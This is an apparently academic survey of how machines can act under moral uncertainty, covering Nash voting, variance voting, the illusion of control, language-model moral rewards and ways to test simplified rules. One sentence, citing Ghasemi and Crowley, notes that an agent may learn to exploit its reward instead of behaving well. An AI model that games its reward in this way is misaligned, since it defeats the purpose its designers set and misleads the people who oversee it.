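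If the theories share a common scale, a designer can use the credence-weighted sum of their scores as the reward and train the agent in the ordinary way. Ecoffet and Lehman studied the harder case of theories without one. They describe their 2021 paper as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning. Its experiments are small. In their method, each theory has its own scores and neural network. The designer sets the credences, and the agent doesn't revise them from experience.

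The agent moves up, down, left or right on a small grid while a trolley advances along a track. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto the side track. The number of people on the main track varies from 1 to 10. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm the agent causes. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, for 10 million steps, which took less than a day on one processor. They saved 20 maps of the agent's behaviour during each run and normally reported the last, but when training was unstable they reported the one they judged closest to the equilibrium.

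### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's first method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes for an episode, which is one run through the problem. Each step then works as follows:

1. Each theory's network assigns every available action a number of votes, which can be negative.
2. The program multiplies the votes by the theory's credence, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
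3. The program subtracts the cost of each theory's votes from its budget. In the main experiments, the cost is the total size of the votes, whether positive or negative.
4. If a theory's votes cost more than it has left, the program shrinks them to fit, and the theory has no votes for the rest of the episode.

The networks train against one another, and each adjusts its votes to maximize its own theory's total score. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no network could raise that score by changing only its own votes.

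Suppose each theory has a budget of 10 votes, and the agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. If the episode contains only one decision, saving votes is pointless. All 10 of utilitarianism's votes go to switching and count as 6, while all 10 of deontology's go to doing nothing and count as 4. The agent switches whether there are two people on the main track or ten. In the experiment, the theory with more credence also won regardless of the stakes.

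Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolley problems in each episode, without revealing during the first how many people the second would involve. A theory that spent its whole budget on the first problem now had none left for the second, and the first decision became somewhat sensitive to stakes. Nash voting therefore responds to stakes only when the future is uncertain.

It also has trouble with compromises. In the double trolley problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, divert the trolley toward two people, or do nothing. These are the scores with five people on the main track:

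| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

Both theories rank diverting the trolley second, close behind their first choice. But apart from minor artifacts, the trained agent never chose it. With the same budgets and credences as before, utilitarianism's 10 votes for pushing count as 6 when weighted by credence. Deontology's votes count as only 4 in total, so they can't outweigh utilitarianism's, whether cast against pushing, for diverting or both. The theory with more credence therefore has no reason to accept its second choice. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, by contrast, delegates expect a lottery, so even the larger party can gain from a deal.

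Part of the problem is that each network learns exactly what its opponent will do. In another experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman randomly assigned each network one of three sets of scores during training: utilitarianism, deontology, or an artificial version of deontology that swapped the scores for pushing and diverting. Neither network had information about which set its opponent was using. When they later tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes diverted the trolley.

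Variance voting reaches the compromise much more easily. If the program rescales the table's scores as a single menu, diverting the trolley wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25 and 75 per cent. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agent also diverted the trolley when the two credences were fairly close.

Adding the doomsday option didn't change the choice under Nash voting, as it had under variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman conjecture that Nash voting satisfies IIA, by which they mean menu independence, but not Pareto. They offer no proof, but cite the doomsday result and the fact that a Nash equilibrium can leave every party worse off than some other outcome. They also raise, but don't investigate, the possibility that one theory's network could learn to steer the agent into situations where another theory has a lot at stake and has to use up its budget.

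### From votes to variance

Nash voting ignores stakes and compromises because a network can put its whole budget behind a slight preference. Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, Variance-SARSA, prevents this by making a theory's votes proportional to the differences between its values. In their derivation, a theory's vote for an action must be its value for that action minus some constant, divided by a scaling factor. Each vote now uses up an amount of budget equal to its square. The constant shifts the votes for every action equally and can't affect the choice, so the best constant is the one that uses the least budget, which is the mean value of the available actions. The scaling factor should make the votes as large as the budget allows. If every theory has the same budget, this means dividing by the square root of the theory's average variance over the episode. The result is the earlier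 formula for variance voting, with learned values in place of fixed scores and an average variance in place of the variance on a single menu. In training, the average covers all the situations the agent visits. The derivation assumes that the sequence of situations is fixed, which Ecoffet and Lehman call a strong simplification, since the votes normally affect what happens next.

When the program rescales each two-option menu separately, it discards the stakes. Averaging over situations restores them, as we can see by treating each trolley episode as one choice between switching and doing nothing. With X people on the main track, utilitarianism favours switching by X − 1 points, which ranges evenly from 0 to 9 over the training episodes. The variance of two scores is a quarter of their squared difference, so the utilitarian variance averages 6.75, and its square root is about 2.6. Deontology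 always favours doing nothing by 1 point, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. After rescaling by these figures, utilitarianism favours switching by (X − 1)/2.6 and deontology opposes it by 2.

| People on the main track | Credence in utilitarianism needed to switch, rescaling each menu | Credence needed, averaging the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84% |
| 5 | 50% | 57% |
| 10 | 50% | 37% |

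Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agent showed the same pattern, switching at lower credences in utilitarianism as the number of people rose. But the thresholds depend on the training episodes. If the number of people had ranged from 1 to 100, the utilitarian standard deviation would have been about 28.6, and the agent would have needed a credence in utilitarianism of 86 per cent, instead of 37, to save ten people. A designer who adds rare disasters to the simulation, perhaps to make the agent safer, therefore reduces utilitarianism's influence on ordinary decisions.

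Ecoffet and Lehman prove that variance voting satisfies Pareto once training has converged. The values and variances are fixed by then, so if one action is at least as good as another on every theory and better on at least one, its credence-weighted total is higher and the agent won't choose the other. They also cite a 2003 result by Russell and Zimdars, which implies the stronger claim that, with fixed variances, learning a separate value for each theory is equivalent to training the agent on one weighted reward, as long as all the theories discount the future at the same rate. The weights then stay the same from one decision to the next, which is why averaging the variance avoided the mistake with the dam, the road and the mine.

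### The illusion of control

Training a separate agent for each theory and combining their values afterwards can produce an agent that does something pointless according to every theory. The method still seems an easy way to save work, because a designer could reuse an existing utilitarian planner.

Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate this with a guard who protects the large man. The agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. Utilitarianism is indifferent to the lie, while deontology counts it as wrong, though much less wrong than pushing. Suppose there are five people on the track, the agent has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in deontology, and the following invented scores have already been rescaled:

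| Course of action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |
| Lie, then push | −1 | −4.5 |
| Lie, then do nothing | −5 | −0.5 |

Q-learning, a common training method, estimates each action's value as if the best possible action will follow. When a program applies it to each theory separately, "best" means best according to that theory. The utilitarian network therefore scores lying as if the agent will push afterwards, giving it −1, which is 4 points better than not lying. The deontological network scores lying as if the agent will stop afterwards, giving it −0.5, which is only half a point worse than not lying. The weighted votes are 1.6 for lying and 0.3 against, so the agent lies. At the next step, pushing is 4 points better than stopping under utilitarianism and 4 points worse under deontology. The weighted votes are now 1.6 for pushing and 2.4 against, so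 the agent stops, having told a lie that saved nobody.

With these numbers, the agent makes this mistake whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between about 11 and 50 per cent. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiment, agents trained with Q-learning often lied without pushing. The mistake is called the illusion of control, because each theory's values are calculated as if that theory will control the agent's later actions.

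Variance-SARSA avoids the mistake by changing how the networks learn. SARSA is a standard method that updates an action's value using the action the agent actually takes next. Here, that is the action that wins the combined vote, except for occasional random exploratory actions, which Ecoffet and Lehman phase out during training. The utilitarian network learns that the agent won't push after lying, so it values the lie at −5, the same as doing nothing. Lying is slightly worse under deontology, so the agent doesn't lie. In the experiment, agents using either Variance-SARSA or Nash voting lied without pushing only in rare cases, which Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to instability in training.

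A better algorithm can recover what is lost to the illusion of control, since neither Arrow's theorem nor the lack of a common scale makes that loss inevitable. But each theory's values then depend on the credences in all the theories, so the designer can't train the networks separately and combine them later.

### A choice that never settles

Variance voting also has a problem that more training can't fix. The policy determines which situations the agent visits, those situations determine the variances, and the variances help determine the policy. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which this loop never settles.

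An agent with equal credence in two theories chooses between two paths. The left path is worth 0 on Theory 1 and 100 on Theory 2, and the right path is worth 100 on Theory 1 and 0 on Theory 2. Each path then leads to a second decision in which one option is better on both theories. On the left path, that option is better by 4 points on Theory 1 and by 20 on Theory 2. On the right path, the differences are 20 points on Theory 1 and 4 on Theory 2.

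Suppose the agent currently goes left. The values of the two paths differ by 100 on both theories, so each theory's variance in the first decision is 50², or 2,500. In the second decision, the variances are 2² = 4 for Theory 1 and 10² = 100 for Theory 2. The averages are therefore

Theory 1: (2,500 + 4)/2 = 1,252
Theory 2: (2,500 + 100)/2 = 1,300

Theory 1 has the smaller variance, so its scores count for slightly more after rescaling. It favours the right path by 0.5 × 100/√1,252, or about 1.413, while Theory 2 favours the left by 0.5 × 100/√1,300, or about 1.387. The right path therefore scores higher overall, and the agent switches to it. On the right path the two variances are reversed, so the left path scores higher and the agent switches back. This cycle repeats for as long as training continues.

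The cause is a decision on which the theories agree. Theory 2 has more at stake in the second decision on the left path, which reduces its influence over the first. Doomsday similarly used up a theory's influence on an option that nobody would choose.

If the agent chose each path half the time, both variances would average 1,276 and the paths would tie, so the policy would be stable. Variance-SARSA can't learn this policy because it always selects the action with the highest total. Ecoffet and Lehman outline another algorithm, Variance-PG, that could learn to choose at random, and they hypothesize that it would always converge. Calculating the scale once from a reference set and storing it would also break the loop.

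Until the designer takes one of these steps, the loss from choosing either path is undefined, because the full rule excludes whichever path the agent is following. The example is deliberately artificial, and the variances converged in all of Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments. Variance voting was unstable only in the guard problem, where the behaviour kept oscillating around an equilibrium. Nash voting was unstable more often, and it never settled when they put two double trolley problems in each episode. They couldn't tell whether a stable equilibrium existed in that case.

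### Changing credences after training

Philosophical arguments can change a designer's credences after an agent is in use. Retraining for every change would take a lot of computation, so Ecoffet and Lehman make the credences an input to the networks. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new credences at random, and the networks learn how the values vary with them. The designer can later enter different credences, and the agent adapts immediately.

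Variance voting needs another network, which learns to predict each theory's average variance from the credences. The variances depend on the credences because changing the credences changes the policy, and therefore the situations the agent visits.

This method doesn't cover theories that were missing during training. Training also becomes harder as the number of theories grows. With two theories, a single number determines both credences, so random draws soon cover the possibilities well. Ten theories require nine numbers, and many combinations will be far from any the agent was trained on.

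Some researchers want credences to change with the circumstances of each decision. *Accounting for Context* proposes lowering the credence in a theory when the machine lacks the computing power to apply it reliably. Its example is the firefighting robot from *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, now in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains insulin that could save many patients if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. It hurriedly predicts that the blockade will continue, but a fuller analysis would show that the blockade will probably end soon.

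Because this forecast is unreliable, the paper reduces the credence in utilitarianism for the left room only. One method multiplies it by a reliability factor of 0.1 and rescales the credences to sum to one, which gives utilitarianism about 0.13. A second method replaces the credence with the reliability factor whenever the factor is lower, which gives 0.2 after rescaling. Utilitarianism scores the left room at 1 and the right at 0, while deontology scores them at 0 and 3. With the second method, MEC selects the right room by 1.2 to 0.2. But the original credences also favor the right room, by 1.2 to 0.6, so the example doesn't show that the adjustment improves the decision.

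Using different credences for different options can also violate Pareto, as the earlier two-theory example showed. The paper compares the violation to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, a university could admit women at a higher rate than men in every department but at a lower rate overall, if a larger share of the women applied to departments that reject most applicants. The comparison explains how the reversal arises, but it doesn't give a machine a reason to choose an option that every theory ranks lower. A poor forecast is a reason to doubt the utilitarian score, but it isn't evidence that utilitarianism is false. The robot could keep its credences fixed and average the utilitarian score over the chances that the blockade continues or ends. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents couldn't use the paper's adjustment,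 because their networks take one set of credences for the whole decision.

### Language models as a source of reward

Writing scores by hand is feasible for a trolley on a grid but much harder for a household robot. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) use a language model to supply the scores. They first train an agent on its practical task alone. The language model then reads a description of each situation and gives each action a probability of being the right one under each of five moral perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. The program combines the five sets of probabilities into a reward for further training, with a penalty if the agent moves too far from the policy it learned first.

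In one of Dubey and colleagues' two tasks, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid with 11 babies on it to fetch milk as quickly as possible. Passing through a crying baby's square comforts it, while passing through a sleeping baby's square wakes it. The trained robot behaved almost perfectly, but a simple handwritten reward, which added a point for each crying baby and subtracted one for each sleeping baby, did even better. Some of the errors came from the language model, GPT-4o-mini, which sometimes recommended moving through a sleeping baby's square when another route was just as short. In the other task, a car had to rescue elderly people trapped in traffic without hitting other vehicles. They found that their method balanced these conflicting goals better than the alternatives they tried, including a handwritten reward.

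This approach moves the slow moral assessment into training, but it doesn't weight the theories equally. The program uses a technique for combining readings from several sensors, which reduces the weight of perspectives that conflict with the others. But a moral theory can conflict with four others and still be true, whereas a thermometer whose reading differs from four others is probably broken. Adding a second, nearly identical version of care ethics would also make both versions seem more credible, because their assessments would be similar.

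The sensor technique then combines the evidence by a rule that, in simple cases, multiplies the probabilities and rescales them. If two perspectives each give one action 0.6 and another 0.4, the combined values are about 0.69 and 0.31. This added confidence is justified if the perspectives are independent evidence about the same fact, but all five come from the same language model.

Combining the theories into one reward also hides how they were traded off. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, criticise single-reward methods for this reason and add that an agent may learn to exploit the reward instead of behaving well. They want researchers to report moral trade-offs explicitly and to check whether an agent's good habits persist when its incentives and surroundings change. Ecoffet and Lehman's design makes this reporting easier because a designer can see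 each theory's value for every action.

Other recent work could supply better components for such a system. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to apply a given moral framework to unfamiliar cases. Its dataset adds utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning to 680 ambiguous scenarios, and the training rewards both the decision and the reasoning behind it. It does not address how to combine the theories. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide a benchmark for testing, *MoralityGym*, made up of moral decisions that unfold over several steps. They used it to test existing methods from safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to pursue a goal while avoiding harm, and found important limitations.

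## Testing a simplified rule against the full one

A trained agent, a shortened list of theories and a table of rough scores all save time, but a designer can't tell from the time saved how much worse the machine's choices have become. Published results seldom help. Stenseke pointed out in 2024 that machine ethics had no benchmarks for comparing ethical systems, so each evaluation applied only to the conditions of its own experiment. Benchmarks such as MoralityGym have appeared since, but a designer still has to measure what a particular shortcut loses.

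### Solving small cases exactly

The designer should first write down the full rule, because a standard chosen afterwards can make the simplified rule look better than it is. She then needs cases small enough to solve exactly, with every option scored under every moral theory.

The simplest test set is one the tester can list completely. Suppose a program has a credence of 0.48 in utilitarianism, 0.32 in deontology and 0.20 in virtue ethics, and each theory ranks three options without ties. The full rule is the Borda rule, which gives an option 2 points for first place, 0 for second and −2 for last, multiplied by the theory's credence. If we label the options A, B and C in the order utilitarianism ranks them, the other two theories can each rank them in six ways, which makes 36 cases.

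| Shortcut | Agrees with the full rule | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism alone (My Favourite Theory) | 27 of 36 cases | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| Utilitarianism and deontology | 27 of 36 cases | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| An option picked at random | 12 of 36 cases, on average | 1.07 | 4.00 |

The first two shortcuts agree with the full rule equally often, but also consulting deontology halves the average loss and more than halves the worst loss. The agreement rate does not distinguish near misses from serious mistakes, so the designer needs the average and worst losses too. My Favourite Theory does worst when deontology and virtue ethics both rank the options B, C, A. It still chooses A, which totals 0.96 − 0.64 − 0.40 = −0.08, while B totals 1.04.

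### Why one case proves little

In the running example, where variance voting is the full rule, the Borda rule loses nothing and My Favourite Theory loses 0.58. The best and worst options are 0.88 apart, so 0.58 is about 66 per cent of the largest possible loss. If the program instead draws one theory at random and splits ties evenly, it selects A half the time, C 30 per cent of the time, and B and D 10 per cent each, for an average loss of 0.54.

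In the 36 cases above, following the favourite theory loses about a tenth as much as a random choice. In the running example it loses more than a random choice, which would lose 0.50 on average across the four options, because T1's favourite does badly under T2. The Borda rule's perfect score in this example is also partly luck, as a small change to the credences will show.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. A shortcut that loses 0.01 points in every decision has the same average loss as one that loses 10 points once in a thousand decisions and nothing otherwise. If 1,000 independent test cases contain no disaster, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, since a rate that high produces a clean test about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a machine that made 10,000 decisions a day would cause about 30 disasters a day. Random sampling finds these cases slowly, so the designer should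 also search for them, for example by looking for decisions in which all the neglected theories agree with one another.

Under variance voting, even someone who looks at the worst loss can miss a disaster. The method rescales each menu separately, so a mistake about pricking someone with a pin can count as much as one about letting a million people die (the contrast is from MacAskill and colleagues). Expressing losses as percentages can also mislead. In the trolley problem with the doomsday option, switching instead of doing nothing loses only 3 per cent of the gap between the best and worst options, because doomsday makes that gap so wide.

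The designer can fix this by also recording the loss on each theory's own scale. In the running example, choosing A instead of B gains 1 point under T1, loses 1 point under T2 and makes no difference under T3. The designer can record these figures without a common scale and compare them across cases within the same theory.

### Changing the inputs

A designer can find some faults without any solved cases by changing an input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then rerunning the shortcut to check for that effect. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

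| Change | Expected result | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply one theory's scores by 10, or add 10 to them | The same choice, except that multiplying may change it if the theories share a common scale | The theory's units or zero point affect the choice |
| Split a theory into two identical halves | The same choice | The shortcut counts theories instead of adding up credence |
| Add an option that every theory ranks below an existing one | The machine never chooses it, and switches between the others only if the full rule does | A violation of Pareto if the machine chooses it; otherwise, a scale that depends on the menu differently from the full rule's |
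| Raise one theory's credence and lower the others in proportion | The choice never moves to an option that the theory ranks lower | The shortcut relies on pairwise contests, separate stages or cutoffs |

The rescaling test catches a common programming error, omitting the rescaling step. A program with this error adds up the raw scores and chooses A in the running example. Dividing T1's scores by 10 makes it choose B, although nothing about T1 has changed. If a program stores its scale, the tester also has to divide the stored standard deviation by 10, or the program will fail a test it should pass.

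Splitting T1 into two halves with a credence of 0.25 each makes T2 the favourite theory. T2 ranks B, C and D equally, and if the program breaks the tie by T1, it chooses B. The loss falls from 0.58 to zero. A designer who looked only at losses would record an improvement, but the program's choice changed because someone listed T1 as two theories.

Options need the same test. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a trolley case in which Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch or push a large man. She has 0.4 credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the options switch, push, nothing. She has 0.3 in a simple Kantian view, which puts doing nothing first and the other two tied for second, and 0.3 in a sophisticated Kantian view, which ranks them nothing, switch, push. Under the Borda rule, flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 0.5 to 0.4. If the program lists flicking the switch left and flicking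 it right as separate options, doing nothing wins by 0.6 to 0.5. The program therefore needs to recognise duplicates and divide one option's measure between them.

For the last test, the designer can raise a credence gradually and note where the choice changes. In the running example, as T3's credence rises from 0.2, variance voting switches from B to T3's favourite, C, at about 0.35 and continues to choose C after that. The Borda rule makes the same switch at about 0.38. Both rules pass the test, but between about 0.35 and 0.38 the Borda rule still chooses B, which is the wrong option, with a loss of up to 0.12.

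The third test needs the full rule for comparison because variance voting and the Borda rule can also give a different result when someone adds a hopeless option. A fault that the simplified rule shares with the full one shouldn't count against the simplification. A failure also doesn't always prove that a rule is bad. *Accounting for Context* presents its own approach's violation of Pareto as evidence that ordinary aggregation overlooks the circumstances of a decision. A designer who accepts that argument should say so before running the test, since almost any failure can look reasonable afterwards.

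### How much say each theory has

A shortcut can have a low average loss and still leave one theory with no influence. The designer can check for this by removing each theory in turn and counting how often the choice changes. In the running example, removing T1 changes variance voting's choice from B to C, and removing T2 changes it from B to A. Removing T3 leaves the choice at B, although T3 has a fifth of the credence.

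One case can't show that T3 has too little say, because MacAskill and colleagues define equal say by a theory's influence "across a wide variety" of decisions. The next table gives the results for the 36 cases. When the designer removes a theory that a shortcut uses, the next most credible theory replaces it.

| Theory removed | Credence | Full rule changes its choice | Two-theory shortcut changes | My Favourite Theory changes |
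|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 48% | 44% | 53% | 67% |
| Deontology | 32% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| Virtue ethics | 20% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Even under the full rule, deontology and virtue ethics have the same influence, despite their different credences. With only three theories, influence often depends on which pairs can outvote the third, and here any pair can. The designer should therefore compare a shortcut's figures with the full rule's, not only with the credences. Compared with the full rule, both shortcuts give utilitarianism too much influence and virtue ethics none.

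Counting how often the choice changes treats trivial and important changes alike. The voting-power definition of equal say avoids this, but it relies on tiny increases in credence, which rarely change the choice, so measuring their effect takes very many cases. Removing a theory entirely is a cruder test but needs fewer cases, and the designer can still weight each change by its size. In the running example, including T1 improves the choice by 1.99 standard deviations on T1's own scores, and including T2 improves it by 2.31 on T2's.

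Removing theories one at a time can miss the influence of a group. If T1 in the running example is split into two halves, removing either half leaves B the winner, but removing both makes C win. The test should therefore also remove closely related theories together.

### When to compute further and when to ask people

The last step is to plot the loss against computing time. Counting operations is better than counting seconds because a modern computer and one from the 1960s need the same number of operations to run the same algorithm, as Stenseke notes. The designer can then convert operations into seconds for the machine's processor.

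In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian use a similar plot, called a performance profile, which shows the quality of a program's action if it is interrupted at a given moment. They study programs that run a fixed series of procedures and act on the result of the best one completed. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single best procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time reduces the action's value by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss.

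When the deadline is unknown, the order in which procedures run matters. In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. Running the procedures from fastest to slowest gives an expected quality of 0.25. Running only the slowest, which has the highest quality, gives 0.21 because it usually doesn't finish in time.

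In the 36 cases, consulting one theory loses 0.11 points on average, consulting two loses 0.06, and consulting all three loses nothing. If each theory takes a second to consult, the program should consult all three when each second of delay loses less than about 0.054 points and only one when it loses more, so consulting exactly two is never best.

A program can do better by checking its partial results. After it has consulted utilitarianism and deontology, virtue ethics can still change the winner in only 18 of the 36 cases. A program that consults virtue ethics only in those cases always picks the same winner as the full rule and uses 2.5 theories on average. This beats following utilitarianism alone as long as the penalty per second is below about 0.073 points. Computer scientists call reasoning about when to reason "metareasoning". People seem to do something similar. *Time Spent Thinking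 in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* finds that players' thinking times reflect how much further thought would help, as estimated with a chess engine.

Beyond some point, more thought does harm. In the simulations in *Pause before action*, accuracy levels off while the losses from thinking longer keep growing, so the net benefit peaks and then declines. A designer can find the same peak for a machine, but only after deciding how much moral loss a second of delay equals, which is itself a moral judgment when the machine is a vehicle about to hit someone.

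A machine can't find out which moral theory is true by computing more, but people might be able to help. Chapter 9 of *Moral Uncertainty* explains how to value their help. The value of moral information is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision made with it minus that of the decision made without it. It is positive only if the information might change the decision, and it grows with the stakes.

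MacAskill and colleagues apply this to a foundation with $10 million to give away. The money could provide 100,000 years of healthy life through a malaria charity, or move 380 million hens out of cages. The foundation's leader is 99 per cent sure that moving the hens has no value, and gives 1 per cent credence to the view that each hen moved is worth a hundredth of a healthy year. Moving the hens therefore has an expected value of 38,000 healthy years, so she favours the malaria charity. If she could learn the truth, there is a 1 per cent chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million healthy years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 healthy years, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's price of $100 per healthy year.

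If philosophical argument reaches the right answer only 90 per cent of the time, its value falls to about $2.3 million. At 75 per cent it is worth roughly $300,000. Below about 73 per cent it is worth nothing, because even an argument in favour of the hens wouldn't justify switching. A machine that refers every difficult case to a committee that is right 70 per cent of the time may therefore be wasting the committee's time.

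In the running example, a program with an infallible adviser would choose A if T1 is true, B, C or D if T2 is true, and C if T3 is true. If the rescaled scores are treated as a common scale, this raises the expected score from 0.50 to 1.07. Advice is therefore worth at most 0.57, and the program shouldn't ask for it if the delay and staff time outweigh that gain.

A narrow margin between two options isn't enough to justify asking. If every theory scores them almost equally, either will do. If half the credence strongly favours one and half strongly favours the other, the totals may be just as close, but knowing which theories are right would be worth a great deal. These considerations suggest a rule:

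1. If the theories not yet consulted can't change the winner, stop computing.
2. If they can, and the expected reduction in loss is worth more than the delay, compute further.
3. When computing stops, ask people if their advice is worth more than it costs and the decision can wait.
4. Otherwise, take the best option found so far.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) likewise treats escalation to human supervisors as one of the ways an agent allocates limited resources. Baum and Slavkovik add that when no option is permissible, seeking outside input or deferring action is itself morally significant. A machine that waits for an answer while a patient deteriorates has made a choice, so waiting should count as one of its options.

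### Whether the full rule is a fair standard

So far the standard has been a rule that the machine may be unable to run. Russell and Subramanian think that artificial intelligence has suffered from standards of this kind. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action at once, which no real machine can do. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the best action, but a chess program of this type might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A machine also can't just work out the best way to deliberate before each decision, because that problem is often harder than the decision itself.

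They propose bounded optimality instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better on average in the environments it will face. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply the idea to human thinking under the name resource rationality. They call it a realistic standard and note that it is attainable by definition.

If the machine has time for only two theories, the lowest average loss it can achieve across the 36 cases is 0.056, by consulting utilitarianism and deontology. My Favourite Theory has an average loss of 0.109. About half of that loss is therefore due to the hardware, and the programmer could have avoided the rest by choosing a better program.

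But bounded optimality still depends on the full rule. To say that one program does better than another, the designer needs a way to score what they do, and Russell and Subramanian place that score outside the agent, as part of the problem the designer sets. Under moral uncertainty, the score has to come from MEC, variance voting or some other full rule. The designer can then use the full rule to measure how far the machine falls short, and bounded optimality to measure how much of that shortfall a better program for the same machine could have avoided.

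The bounded standard is also hard to use because nobody may be able to identify the best program, even though one exists by definition. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs, and Russell and Subramanian find the best one only for simple machines, such as a mail sorter. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the problem evolution would have to solve to produce resource-rational minds is intractable. A designer who searches a large space of programs probably faces similar difficulties. In practice, a designer can only compare a shortcut with the best alternative anyone has found.

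Designers can also excuse a simplified rule's results by choosing a convenient penalty for computing time. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, warns against inferring that people use resources optimally from a method that assumes they do. Designers can make the same mistake. In the 36 cases, anyone who wants to defend My Favourite Theory can set the penalty at 0.08 points per second, which makes that rule beat consulting more theories. The designer should therefore fix both the time penalty and the full rule before the test.

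### Criteria and procedures

Another defence of shortcuts relies on moral philosophy's distinction between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing acts. A utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one with the best results and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating, because calculating takes time and people do it badly. Similarly, MEC can be the criterion for a machine's choices without being the procedure it runs. Baum and Slavkovik think the main challenge in designing moral machines is finding adequate procedures, more than identifying criteria.

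On this view, using a simplified rule is a fault only if another feasible procedure would choose better. Russell and Subramanian find a similar idea in the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the example of a philosophy department's procedure for admitting doctoral students. Like him, they conclude that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

The distinction suits theories in which a procedure is judged by its results. In other theories, it matters how the machine reaches its decision. Someone refused a hospital bed might reasonably object that the program drew a moral theory at random, even if the draw selected the same option as the full rule. Van de Poel (2025) argues in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* that public decisions affecting much of the population need a justification in terms of moral reasons. A trained network may not provide one, even if it matches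 the full rule in every test. If the procedure matters under some of the theories, the designer should use those theories to score the procedures as well as the choices.

### The regress

A more fundamental objection is that the theories can disagree about which shortcut is best, so choosing one already requires a rule for combining theories. If that rule also needs too much computing power, the designer needs a shortcut for choosing shortcuts, and so on. The table gives each theory's average score, on a scale from −2 to 2, for the options that each of the four rules selects in the 36 cases.

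| Rule | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism alone | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Utilitarianism and deontology | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| One theory drawn at random | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Full rule | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The crudest shortcut scores better than the full rule under utilitarianism, and a random draw scores better than the other two shortcuts under virtue ethics. The average loss seems to settle which rule is best only because the designer has already weighted the theories by credence and combined them with the Borda rule.

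Russell and Subramanian have a good answer to the practical part of the regress, which is to choose a program once instead of choosing how to deliberate before every decision. The designer can do this in advance, with far more time than the machine will have, and may need to compare only five or six programs. If the comparison takes 28 hours and the machine then makes a million decisions, the comparison averages a tenth of a second per decision. The designer can therefore use the full rule to choose the shortcut, even though the machine can't use it to choose its actions.

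Some comparisons don't need a rule for combining theories. In the table, the full rule scores higher than a random draw under all three theories, so the Pareto principle is enough to prefer it. A designer can discard every shortcut that scores lower under every theory than some alternative the machine can run, and may have only two or three left.

Neither reply explains why the full rule is the right one. A designer who is unsure whether to use MEC or variance voting is uncertain about how to handle uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues say a related question, how to act when unsure about decision theory itself, needs further work. The philosophical regress therefore remains, but it is as much a problem for the full rule as for the shortcuts.

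### When the solved cases are unrepresentative

Cases small enough to solve exactly may differ from those the machine will face. In the 36 cases, every combination of rankings is equally likely, but real theories often agree. If deontology and virtue ethics always ranked the options the same way, only six of the cases could occur. My Favourite Theory would then agree with the full rule in three of the six, and its average loss would double to 0.23. Test cases may also have too short a time horizon. In the example of the moderator choosing whom to sanction, looking two steps ahead favoured the wrong choice, so a test limited to two-step cases would have approved that choice.

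Designers have several ways to test beyond the cases they can solve:

- **Increase the size gradually.** They can measure the loss with 5, 10, 20 and 40 options. If it keeps rising, the small cases are too optimistic.
- **Build large cases around a known answer.** They can generate thousands of options and make sure that one of them scores highest under every theory. The full rule must choose it, so nobody has to solve the case. These cases are easy in one respect, because the theories agree on the winner, so passing them proves less than failing them.
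- **Use limits instead of exact losses.** The stopping bound caps the loss from theories not yet consulted. Distortion gives a guarantee too, but often one too pessimistic to be useful.
- **Recheck real decisions later.** Fully scoring the earlier example of a thousand options takes about 14 hours, so one computer could check about 50 decisions a month. Choosing them at random gives a fair estimate of the average loss, but 50 cases can easily miss a rare disaster.

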